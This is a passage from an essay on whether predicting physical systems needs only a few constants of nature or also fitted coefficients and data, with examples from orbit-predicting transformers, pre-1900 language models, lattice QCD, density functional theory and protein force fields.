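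Their experiments with the board game Othello support this explanation. They trained networks on transcripts of games until almost every move the networks predicted was legal, then trained the networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones, so the networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

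*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem in the orbit transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of 768 numbers, initially random. The network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from these lists with a linear formula, the best R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. It is hard to calculate a distance, let alone 1/r², from positions this imprecise.

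More data can repair this, and Liu and colleagues measured the price. In small experiments with sine waves, the remaining error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Ordinary coordinates, in which neighbouring positions have neighbouring values, avoid this cost entirely. They bring a difficulty of their own, because small errors build up when the network's predictions become its next inputs, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely cured that.

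Even then, the network learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force law. When Liu and colleagues let it use up to 100 previous positions, a linear formula applied to its internal activity recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When they restricted the network to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

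This is good evidence for part of the few-constants view. The restriction is simply that the future depends only on the recent past, and it contains no measured numbers. Together with two other general assumptions, it produced something that training on 20 billion tokens had not.

But Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they knew that Newton's equation of motion needs exactly two positions. Networks with a longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, so selecting by accuracy would have favored the networks that had learned Kepler's ellipses instead. They also had to know about forces to look for them in the network, because it does not write out an equation.

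Two positions were also enough only because every orbit in this experiment had the same central mass, which the network could learn during training. If the stars had different masses, as in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the network could not determine how strongly a particular star pulls, because two positions are not enough to calculate an acceleration.

Researchers can also build more physics into a network. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Pablo Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design and used it to recover his law of gravitation from orbital data.

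### Relativity from old books

In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. Researchers would give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have two centuries of astronomical tables, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Riemann's geometry, but it would have to make the discovery without new data.

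It would also already have part of the answer, because Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and his comparison of gravity with steady acceleration in 1907.

Excluding knowledge from after 1911 requires training a new model on older text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a present-day model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

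For his project Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. That cutoff is too early for Hassabis's exact test, so Hla tested the model on the physics of the following years. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, lists evidence from the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay. The model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for this evidence. Some of its answers resembled the ideas that physicists later adopted.

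Those ideas could have reached the model from modern sources in several ways. Hla's prompts named the assumptions to doubt, and choosing which assumption to doubt was arguably the hardest part of the original discoveries. In later stages of training, modern language models wrote examples and judged answers. A judge trained on quantum theory can steer a model towards it by rewarding the right sort of answer, without stating the theory. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla also trained his standard version on some text written after 1900, and he trained a separate version without it. Hla thinks the model is probably parroting.

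Its failure to do more is also weak evidence about what the records of 1900 contain, because the model is small and can barely follow an argument in physics. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as this model was trained on.

Larger models of this kind now exist, but with different cutoffs. *GPT-1905* describes another model of the same size, which Hla trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. According to *Introducing talkie*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a much larger model is planned. But relativity and quantum mechanics were in textbooks by 1931, so talkie can't be used to test whether a model could discover them.

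The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) comes closest to Hassabis's date. Its developers checked for leaks of later text by testing it on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and found that events start to become harder for the model to predict around its cutoff. This is evidence against large leaks, but the check could miss a single modern preface that explains relativity. Modern image-reading models can also insert present-day facts when they transcribe scans of old books, so talkie's developers avoided them, as *Time Machine Experiments* explains.

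### Whether there was enough evidence

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew. Zahavy says that learning from data requires errors to correct, and that Newton's theory of gravity had almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all substances equally. The only known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Other important evidence, such as the Sun's bending of starlight, came after general relativity.

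Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it could not produce the assumptions, because Einstein reached them by imagining physical experiences, such as being in an accelerating lift. He concludes that AI systems will need simulated worlds to act in. Einstein's description of his own thinking makes this a reasonable idea to try, but it does not show that a system trained on text could not reach the same assumptions another way.

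One reply to the argument from scarce data is based on description length. A learner that prefers short programs has a reason to replace a theory that fits perfectly if a shorter one fits as well. In Newton's theory it is a coincidence that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and Einstein's theory removes the coincidence. Zahavy anticipates this reply and answers that relativity's simplicity became apparent only after years of trying and abandoning equations, and that a learner that favors short descriptions might add the hypothetical planet Vulcan before it tried curved space.

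That is plausible for a learner that improves its theory in small steps. The saving is also modest, because a Newtonian can remove the coincidence with a one-line rule that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Real learners might therefore get stuck, though Solomonoff's ideal procedure would not.

Still, the relevant records included not just observations of falling bodies and planets but also decades of measurements of light and electricity, on which special relativity rests. Special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. The literature of 1911 thus contained a serious contradiction, and Zahavy himself thinks a modern AI could find it.

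More than one theory could resolve it. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler one in 1912 and 1913, but it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction. Einstein's own draft theory of 1913 did not explain Mercury's orbit either, and Zahavy lists this among the problems that led Einstein to abandon the draft. This one discrepancy in the astronomical tables was enough to rule out both theories, though it would hardly have suggested general relativity to anyone.

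Zahavy's history also contains one of the best examples supporting the few-constants view. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations for general relativity but rejected them, because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake and needed no new measurement to do it, so a better reasoner with the same records could have finished the theory much earlier.

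### Laws that nobody has read about

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI's contributions to physics in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* As of July 2026, they found accurate predictions and some new formulas, but no case in which an AI system had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework. Such discoveries are rare among human physicists too, so a few years without one is not strong evidence of a fixed limit on AI. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws that appear in no training text.

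*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could work out the laws of invented worlds. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (F = mv). Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models read 10 to 12 descriptions of events in everyday language, worked out rules, put them into usable form and predicted numbers for new situations. To pass, a model had to succeed at every stage.

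Together, the three models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but often got the size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When asked to review their own work, they reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

The failures are better explained by the models' prior, which comes from human text, where F = ma appears very often, than by a preference for short laws. F = mv is just as short and if anything simpler, because acceleration takes an extra step to define. The prior reduces the need for new data in a world like ours but hinders the models in a world with other laws. The trials used language models judged partly by other language models, so they do not show how a system designed to search for laws would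 perform.

Shalyt and colleagues also question whether a simple law always exists. They suggest that physicists have found so many because events at very different scales often hardly affect each other. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without knowing anything about its atoms. But the important effects among the electrons in a solid often cannot be separated by scale, and similar difficulties are common in chemistry and biology. The basic equations still hold in these cases, but there may be no short formula for how a particular material behaves, and an accurate prediction without one may be the best anyone can get.

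## From the constants of nature to the properties of a solid

The Standard Model, the theory physicists use for all known particles and every force except gravity, depends on 19 numbers. Nine are the masses of the six quarks and of the electron and its two heavier relatives. Three set the strengths of the forces, four describe how quarks change into one another, and two describe the Higgs field. The last is an angle in the theory of the strong force, which is either zero or extremely small. Neutrinos also have mass, which adds three masses and at least four numbers for how they change into one another, for a total of about 26. No accepted theory derives these values, so physicists have to measure them.

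All 26 constants of nature, to the precision physicists have reached, fit into a few hundred bits, less than a line of text. An atom or a crystal depends directly on even fewer numbers, mainly the mass of the electron, the strength of the electric force, and the charges and masses of the nuclei. The charges are whole numbers listed in the periodic table. Atoms and crystals should therefore be among the systems where the few-constants view is most likely to be right.

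### Hydrogen

A hydrogen atom is one electron bound to one proton. The electric force pulls the electron inwards, but quantum mechanics gives an electron more kinetic energy the more tightly something confines it. For an electron at a distance of about r, the total energy is roughly

E(r) = ħ²/(2mₑr²) − αħc/r

where mₑ is the electron's mass, c the speed of light and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. The fine-structure constant α, a pure number of about 1/137, gives the strength of the electric force. The energy is lowest at r = ħ/(αmₑc), about 0.053 nanometres, where

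E = −½α²mₑc²

Since mₑc² is about 511,000 electronvolts (eV), this comes to −13.6 eV, and it takes 13.6 eV to pull the electron away. The shortcut of giving the electron a single distance happens to produce exactly the right answer. Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics for slow particles, gives the same lowest energy and all the higher ones as well:

Eₙ = −13.6 eV/n², for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

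A hydrogen atom that drops from n = 3 to n = 2 emits light with an energy of 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 eV, a red line at 656 nanometres. The same calculation gives the other lines of the main spectrum, so two measured numbers, α and mₑ, are enough to predict an unlimited list of wavelengths.

One of the numbers in this calculation used to be a fitted coefficient. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for hydrogen's visible lines, with one coefficient that he chose to match the measurements. In 1913 Niels Bohr calculated that coefficient from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant. People who hold the few-constants view expect that many of today's fitted coefficients will eventually be calculated from constants of nature too.

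Greater precision requires more measured numbers. The proton moves a little as the electron goes round it, which changes the energies by about one part in 1,800, so the next decimal places depend on the ratio of the two masses. Much finer corrections depend on the proton's radius.

### The mass of the proton

A proton consists of quarks held together by the strong force. Its mass is not one of the 26 parameters because it follows in principle from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the part of the Standard Model that describes this force. *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (Dürr, Fodor and colleagues, 2009) reports this calculation for the proton and other hadrons, the particles made of quarks. Protons and neutrons account for more than 99 percent of the mass of ordinary matter. About 95 percent of their mass is the energy of the quarks and gluons confined inside them, which counts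 as mass by E = mc².

Nobody can solve the equations of QCD by hand at the energies inside a proton. Dürr and colleagues replaced continuous space and time with a grid of points and used a supercomputer to average over many random configurations of the fields, weighted as the theory requires. They did this for three grid spacings, from 0.125 to 0.065 femtometres (a proton is about 1.7 femtometres across), and extrapolated to a spacing of zero. Simulating quarks as light as the real ones would have taken too much computing time, so they also extrapolated from heavier ones.

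The calculation needs three inputs: the average mass of the up and down quarks, the mass of the strange quark, and the strength of the force. Nobody can weigh a quark on its own, so Dürr and colleagues set the inputs by matching the measured masses of three hadrons, the pion, the kaon and the Xi. They then calculated nine other masses, all within about 3 percent of the measured values. For the proton and neutron, whose masses they treated as equal, they obtained 0.936 GeV (billion electronvolts) with an uncertainty of about 0.033 GeV. The measured value is 0.939 GeV. The uncertainties of the other eight masses ranged from about 1.4 to 9 percent. Matching the mass of the Omega particle instead of the Xi gave results that agreed with the first set.

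The calculation therefore predicted nine masses from three measured ones, but only with great effort. Physicists had known the equations since the early 1970s, and even a cruder version of the calculation, which left out the effect of short-lived quark pairs, took almost 20 years and agreed with experiment only to within about 10 percent. Particle physicists had already measured all nine masses, the proton's far more accurately than anyone could calculate it, so the calculation was mainly useful as a test of QCD.

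Similar calculations also work in reverse, inferring constants of nature from measured properties. According to *Lattice QCD at the physical point* (2010), no standard experimental method can measure the masses of the three lightest quarks, but calculations can determine them to better than 2 percent from the masses of hadrons. Finding these masses requires both measurements and an enormous amount of computing.

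### Twenty-eight electrons

An ideal crystal obeys the same equation as hydrogen, with the same constants. Calculating its properties at a given temperature and pressure requires no other measured numbers, only a list of the atoms it contains. The calculation is difficult because the crystal has so many electrons.

The solution of Schrödinger's equation is a wavefunction. For hydrogen, it assigns a number to every position of the electron, so a coarse grid with 10 points along each of three dimensions needs 1,000 numbers. Two electrons repel each other, so the wavefunction needs a number for every pair of positions, a million in all. Each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000. In a sequel to the post about the falling apple, titotal uses table salt as an example. One sodium and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, which gives 10⁸⁴ numbers, about 10,000 times the number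 of atoms in the observable universe.

This count applies to writing down the whole wavefunction, which physicists rarely need to do. Quantum Monte Carlo methods sample it at random points, and other methods leave out the parts that contribute almost nothing. For small molecules, such methods can give energies about as accurate as good measurements. As with the routes between cities, the figure of 10⁸⁴ rules out only the most direct method and is a poor guide to how much computation the best one needs.

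### One unknown term

Most physicists and chemists instead use density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a system of electrons depends only on its electron density, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. On the coarse grid, describing the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. A functional is a rule that turns a whole density into a single number, such as an energy.

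A year later Kohn and Lu Sham divided the energy into four parts:

E[n] = Tₛ[n] + E_ext[n] + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

Here n is the density. Tₛ is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have this density but do not repel each other, E_ext is the attraction to the nuclei, and E_H is the electrical repulsion between different parts of the density. A computer can calculate these three without any physical approximation. The fourth part, the exchange-correlation energy E_xc, covers everything else about how electrons avoid each other. It is much smaller than the others, but chemical bonds depend on it.

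The theory is exact if E_xc is exact. The same functional applies to every molecule and material, and it contains no information beyond the laws and constants already in Schrödinger's equation. But Hohenberg and Kohn proved only that the functional exists. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to compute it for every possible system would also solve problems that computer scientists believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. Good approximations are still possible for the materials people care about, and researchers have proposed hundreds.

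Some of these approximations have no coefficients fitted to measurements. The oldest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas of the same density, whose energy theorists can calculate. A functional from 1996 called PBE also considers how steeply the density changes. It multiplies the exchange energy of the uniform gas by

F(s) = 1 + κ − κ/(1 + μs²/κ)

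where s measures the steepness. The value κ = 0.804 comes from a mathematical bound on the energy. As *Systematic Error Estimation for Chemical Reaction Energies* (2016) explains, other constants in PBE come from limiting cases that theorists can solve, and one of them is simply (1 − ln 2)/π², about 0.031. These numbers have the same status as the 2π in the pendulum formula. The formula around them is still a guess, however, and researchers have produced several variants by keeping it and changing the constants. Tuning the constants for one particular property can make PBE more accurate for that property.

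*Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (2015) introduced a successor, SCAN. Its developers chose the coefficients to satisfy mathematical constraints and to match a few simple reference systems. They fitted one coefficient to the exchange-correlation energy of the helium atom, and none to a molecule or solid. SCAN still gives very good predictions of the energy needed to break molecules into atoms, the weak attraction between molecules and the spacing of atoms in solids. Its predictions of the energy barriers that slow chemical reactions are poor.

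The functional that chemists have used most, B3LYP, has three fitted coefficients:

E_xc = aE_x(exact) + bE_x(B88) + (1 − a − b)E_x(LDA) + cE_c(LYP) + (1 − c)E_c(LDA)

The subscripts x and c stand for exchange and correlation, the two parts of the unknown term, and the names in brackets are earlier approximations. According to *Review of approximations for the exchange-correlation energy in density-functional theory* (2021), the values a = 0.20, b = 0.72 and c = 0.81 came from matching the energies of atoms and small molecules. But Axel Becke had fitted them for a different functional. According to *Hartree-Fock & Density Functional Theory* (2020), the makers of a popular program replaced one of the ingredients, probably put in the wrong version of another by mistake, and never refitted the coefficients, but chemists adopted the result anyway. The three values can't be constants of nature,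 since they still worked well in a formula they were not fitted for.

Other functionals have far more coefficients. Donald Truhlar and his colleagues built the Minnesota functionals by choosing a very flexible formula, using physical constraints to set some of its coefficients, and fitting the rest to a large set of reference data, as described in *Noncovalent Interactions in Density-Functional Theory* (2014). Some of these functionals have over 50 adjustable coefficients before the constraints are applied, according to *Machine learning for accuracy in density functional approximations* (2023). *Thirty years of density functional theory in computational chemistry* compares 200 functionals on nearly 5,000 data points. Choosing among so many also uses data, because a chemist usually picks a functional that has done well on similar molecules.

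Like the pendulum's drag coefficient, all these coefficients stand in for a calculation, and a reasoner with enough computing power would not need them.

### The band gap of diamond

titotal uses a property called the band gap to argue that no reasoner can count on having enough. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It affects the colour of an LED, the light that a solar cell absorbs and the working of a transistor. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap of an arbitrary crystal to within 1 percent, given its structure and composition, and answers that current methods can't do it at all.

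LDA often gives a gap less than half the true size. A more accurate method called GW calculates in more detail how the other electrons respond when an electron is added or removed. titotal cites a 2006 comparison in which a fast version of GW was sometimes wrong by 20 percent or more. The full version did much better, but was still off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 11 percent for zinc oxide and 8 percent for diamond, which has one of the simplest crystal structures.

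The computing time for LDA grows roughly as N³ and for GW roughly as N⁴, where N is the number of electrons that take part in bonding. To illustrate, titotal supposes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that the two methods differ only in the exponent.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
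| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These timings are illustrative, since real programs differ in many other ways, but computing time does grow this steeply. A GW calculation with ten times as many electrons takes 10,000 times as long.

Some of the error in the gaps comes from the usual way of calculating them in DFT, which takes the difference between two energy levels of the imaginary electrons. That difference would generally be wrong even with the exact functional. The full GW calculation made diamond's gap 8 percent too wide mostly because it left out the vibrations of the atoms, which continue even at absolute zero and narrow the gap of about 5.5 eV by 0.3 to 0.4 eV. Physicists can calculate this effect, so most of the error disappears without any new coefficient.

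titotal expects readers to reply that a superintelligence would find a better approximation, and asks how anyone who has not studied quantum chemistry could be sure of that. The accuracy that a calculation can reach in a given time has a mathematical limit, and no law guarantees that the limit is convenient. This is a fair answer to people who assume that intelligence removes every obstacle. But nobody knows where the limit is for real crystals, and Schuch and Verstraete's proof concerns the hardest possible cases. Some readers objected that a clever theorist who cared only about diamond could probably do better than a general method, and that a chess champion wins without playing perfectly. titotal allows that machine learning or quantum computers might help.

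Inaccurate calculations can also make many experiments unnecessary. titotal describes how researchers looking for a new material run a rough calculation on thousands of candidates, discard perhaps 90 percent, apply slower and better methods to the rest, and then make only a handful in the laboratory. The rough calculation only has to rank most of the good candidates near the top.

### Better energies from worse densities

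Fitted coefficients that stand in for a calculation might work only for systems like those in the fit. Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of this in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*. They used 128 functionals from different decades to calculate the electron densities of 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons, and compared the results with nearly exact densities. The calculated densities improved until the early 2000s, as theory advanced, and then became worse on average, although the published energies were still improving.

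A large fraction of the modern functionals gave worse electron densities than functionals from 1974. Medvedev and colleagues blamed this on functionals whose developers had given up physical constraints for flexibility. *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), a press release from Medvedev's institute, describes the usual procedure as tuning about 20 parameters to the energies and shapes of a few hundred molecules at most. The best functionals all came from theory. Two of the researchers, John Perdew and Jianwei Sun, had themselves developed theory-based functionals, including SCAN.

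Good energies can come from bad densities because two errors can cancel. The functional error is what an approximate functional would still get wrong with the exact density. The density-driven error is the rest, which arises because the calculation uses its own density instead. *Improving results by improving densities* (2022) explains that this density need not be the best one because it minimises the approximate energy, and the minimum of a wrong functional can be at the wrong density. Fitting only to energies therefore favours any coefficients that make the sum of the two errors small, even if each error is large. The network that predicted orbits without a force law had a similar weakness because it was trained only to predict positions.

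The chemist Kasper Kepp disputed how much this matters. His *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"* argues that the result depends on very compact, highly charged ions that have little to do with chemistry, such as fluorine stripped of five electrons. An earlier version, *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (2017), adds that the decline was due to one group's recent functionals, while other recent ones did well. It also objects that Medvedev and colleagues compared the density errors for atoms and ions with energy errors for other systems.

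Sim, Song and Burke (2018), in *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*, raised the more basic problem that a density has a value at every point, so there are endless ways to sum up its error in one number, and different ways produce different rankings. In their example, the helium density from a Minnesota functional called M11 crosses the exact density at six distances from the nucleus, so M11 would look perfect if the error were measured only there. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows why anyone ranking functionals needs to justify their choice of error measure.

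Sim and colleagues proposed measuring a density's error by its effect on the energy. By that measure, they found no evidence that heavily fitted functionals have worse densities, and nearly all of the energy error in the atoms and ions that Medvedev and colleagues had used came from the functional itself. They also found errors that cancel in PBE, a functional without fitted coefficients that Burke, one of Sim's coauthors, had helped invent. For the hydrogen atom, PBE has a functional error of 0.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol, the usual unit of energy in chemistry) and a density-driven error of −0.4 kcal/mol, so its total energy is nearly exact only because the two errors cancel.

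For other calculations, the density matters a great deal. PBE underestimates the barrier to the reaction of hydrogen chloride with a methyl radical by 6.0 kcal/mol. With a density from an older method called Hartree–Fock, the error shrinks to 1.8 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction by a factor of about five, so the predicted reaction is about 25,000 times too fast with the larger error and about 20 times too fast with the smaller one. Researchers have since applied the same division of errors to solids, using quantum Monte Carlo calculations as the reference. According to *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026), both kinds of error remain in every type of functional.

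The objections weaken the claim that the whole field was going in the wrong direction, but there is still reason to be cautious about fitting. A functional's success on a few hundred molecules is limited evidence that it will work on a different kind of molecule. Testing it on other systems can provide better evidence, however many coefficients it has.

### Functionals trained on calculations

Machine learning takes fitting much further. *Learning to Approximate Density Functionals* reports that trained functionals could be more accurate than human-designed ones, even in some very difficult cases. They did not generalize as easily, however, and standard programs did not include them.

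Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), mainly at Microsoft Research, presented a functional called Skala in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*. It appears to have overcome much of this problem for small molecules. Skala is a neural network with 385,217 parameters, and the 2026 version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, such as that between a molecule and its separate atoms. All of these values were calculated with computationally demanding wavefunction methods, which Luise and colleagues chose because they agree with experiments to within about 1 kcal/mol.

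Skala was trained in two stages. In the first, the network learned to produce the accurate energies from densities calculated with B3LYP. In the second, much shorter stage, it used densities from its own calculations. B3LYP's coefficients, fitted in the 1990s, therefore played a small part in training a functional meant to replace them. Luise and colleagues also used an existing correction for the weak long-range attraction between molecules, which Skala does not yet learn.

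They tested Skala on a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. They had removed from its training data every system of more than two atoms with the same bonding structure as one in the tests. Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best conventional functional in the comparison and 6.4 for B3LYP. Skala was the most accurate on 32 of the 55 sets. On a separate collection of 200 energies for breaking small molecules into atoms, its average error was 1.23 kcal/mol, or 0.92 without the 17 cases whose electronic structure is unlike anything in the training data.

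Skala's results were uneven. Its average error for different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms was about 8 kcal/mol, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP. Luise and colleagues also mention a recent rival with an overall error of 2.47, lower than Skala's. Its developers had included part of the test collection in the training data, so that figure is a poorer guide to its accuracy on new molecules.

Dipole moments can help reveal the cancellation that worried Medvedev and colleagues, because they depend on how the electron density is spread over a molecule. Compared with accurate values for 151 structures, Skala's dipole moments had a typical error about 14 percent smaller than that of the best of seven conventional functionals. The energies and dipole moments improved together during the second stage of training. This is good evidence that the accurate energies do not come from bad densities, at least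 in molecules like these.

Data also replaced some of the theory. In the exact theory, the way electrons avoid each other must increase their kinetic energy. Luise and colleagues did not build this constraint into Skala's network. A version trained only on the energies for breaking molecules into atoms mostly violated it, but the version trained on the full data satisfied it for all the atoms they checked. They did build in several other constraints.

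Skala is evidence for both views. It needed no new measurements of molecules, because a known law and enough computing can produce reference data, as the few-constants view implies. But its formula has several hundred thousand coefficients, and its accuracy depends on the variety of the examples. Its errors fell when Luise and colleagues added reactions, barriers and weak attractions between molecules to the training data. They have tested it on molecules, so the results are little evidence of how well it predicts the band gaps of solids.

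Interatomic potentials leave out the electrons and calculate the energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, which makes it practical to simulate many thousands of atoms. Protein simulations have long relied on simpler versions. Recent potentials are neural networks trained mostly on DFT data. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations made with the functional that came second to Skala in the comparison above. Developers usually test such a potential on DFT results held back from training. A small error on that test shows only that the potential reproduces DFT results well, and Luise and colleagues note that models trained on DFT inherit its limitations.

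Calculating training data also has to take a practical amount of computation. Accurate wavefunction methods are practical for small molecules but rarely for a large piece of a solid surface with its defects. Some people who work with these methods argue that for such unfamiliar systems, only an experiment can show which approximation to trust. A more capable reasoner might find an accurate method that needs less computation, or notice patterns in existing results that people have missed. But without an accurate calculation or an experiment to compare with, it would have difficulty knowing whether its answer was right.

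### Impurities

Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation would describe only the crystal specified as input. titotal points out that predicting the precise band gap of a real piece of silicon requires knowing whether its atoms form a regular crystal, what impurities it contains, and its temperature and pressure. Crystalline silicon has a gap of about 1.1 eV, but the disordered silicon in some cheap solar cells has a gap of about 1.7 eV.

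Traces of other elements hardly change the gap, but they can greatly change how well silicon conducts electricity. A cubic centimetre of pure silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, but at room temperature only about 10¹⁰ electrons are free to carry current. If one atom in five million is replaced by phosphorus, each phosphorus atom releases an electron, which raises the number of free electrons to about 10¹⁶. The silicon then conducts several hundred thousand times better.

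Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to calculate what phosphorus does in silicon, but the equation does not contain the amount of phosphorus in a particular sample. That amount is part of the sample's starting state. It depends on where the raw material came from and what happened in the furnace, which someone has to measure or look up in a record.

A few measurements are often enough, because the positions of the individual phosphorus atoms make little difference to a large sample. An engineer who knows that phosphorus is the only impurity can work out its concentration from the electrical resistance. If the silicon might also contain boron, whose atoms capture the electrons that phosphorus releases, the resistance depends mostly on the difference between the two amounts. A sample with a lot of both can have nearly the same resistance as one with a little phosphorus, and telling them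 apart requires a second kind of measurement.

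## Protein folding by physics and by data

Nobody can deduce how much phosphorus a piece of silicon contains, but a gene specifies a protein completely. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, of 20 kinds, and the gene gives their order, or sequence. In water, most chains fold into one compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen or digest food.

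Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that the sequence can be enough to determine the shape. They worked with ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids with four bonds between pairs of sulphur atoms. They unfolded it with urea and a chemical that breaks these bonds, and it stopped working. When they removed both chemicals, the chain folded up again by itself and recovered nearly all its activity. The eight sulphur atoms can pair up in 105 ways, so random pairing would have given the right result only about 1 percent of the time. Anfinsen concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its normal surroundings. (Free energy weighs a molecule's energy against the number of ways the molecule and the water around it can arrange themselves.)

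If this principle holds, someone who knows a protein's sequence and the laws of physics needs no further measurement to predict its shape. Some proteins are exceptions because they have no fixed shape or switch between two. But the principle holds widely enough that *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes protein structures as fully specified by their sequences, even though biologists struggled for half a century to predict the structures from the sequences.

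In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes because the forces between their atoms steer the chain, so it does not have to try every shape. A predictor can calculate those forces and follow the chain as it folds, or it can try to guess the final shape directly, which, as *Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* explains, does not require getting the folding process right.

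### Simulating the atoms

A force field is a formula for the energy of a molecule in terms of the positions of its atoms. Most protein simulations use a form that *On the design space between molecular mechanics and machine learning force fields* (2024) calls simple and crude but practical:

U = Σ K_r(r − r₀)² + Σ K_θ(θ − θ₀)² + Σ K_φ[1 + cos(nφ − φ₀)] + Σ 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] + Σ kq₁q₂/r

The formula treats a chemical bond as a spring with stiffness K_r and natural length r₀, and it treats the angle θ between two bonds the same way. The cosine term describes how the energy changes when part of the molecule twists around a bond. The term with ε and σ makes two atoms attract each other weakly when they are close and repel strongly when they begin to overlap. The last term is the electrical energy of the atoms' charges q.

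Only k, which sets the strength of the electric force, is a constant of nature. The other numbers depend on the type of atom and its neighbours, and according to *An Introduction to Biomolecular Simulations and Docking* (2014) there may be several hundred of them. *Towards empirical force fields that match experimental observables* (2020) explains where they come from. Chemists traditionally calculate the charges for the AMBER force field with quantum mechanics, using fragments of up to a few dozen atoms. For the OPLS force field, they obtained ε and σ from the heat needed to vaporise simple liquids such as benzene. Other coefficients come from spectra or crystal structures.

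Some researchers have also fitted force fields to measured protein structures. *Optimization of protein force-field parameters with the Protein Data Bank* describes adjusting a version of AMBER to match 100 known structures. Some of the smaller charges changed sign, which suggests that these coefficients partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the formula, as the fitted coefficients of density functionals do.

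In principle, quantum mechanics could supply all of these numbers or replace the formula. *A quantum-mechanical framework for million-atom scale biological systems* reports approximate quantum calculations for whole proteins of up to 1,447 amino acids, but each calculation gives the energy of only one shape. To simulate folding, a computer must calculate the force on every atom, advance the atoms' positions by about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), and repeat. A millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps.

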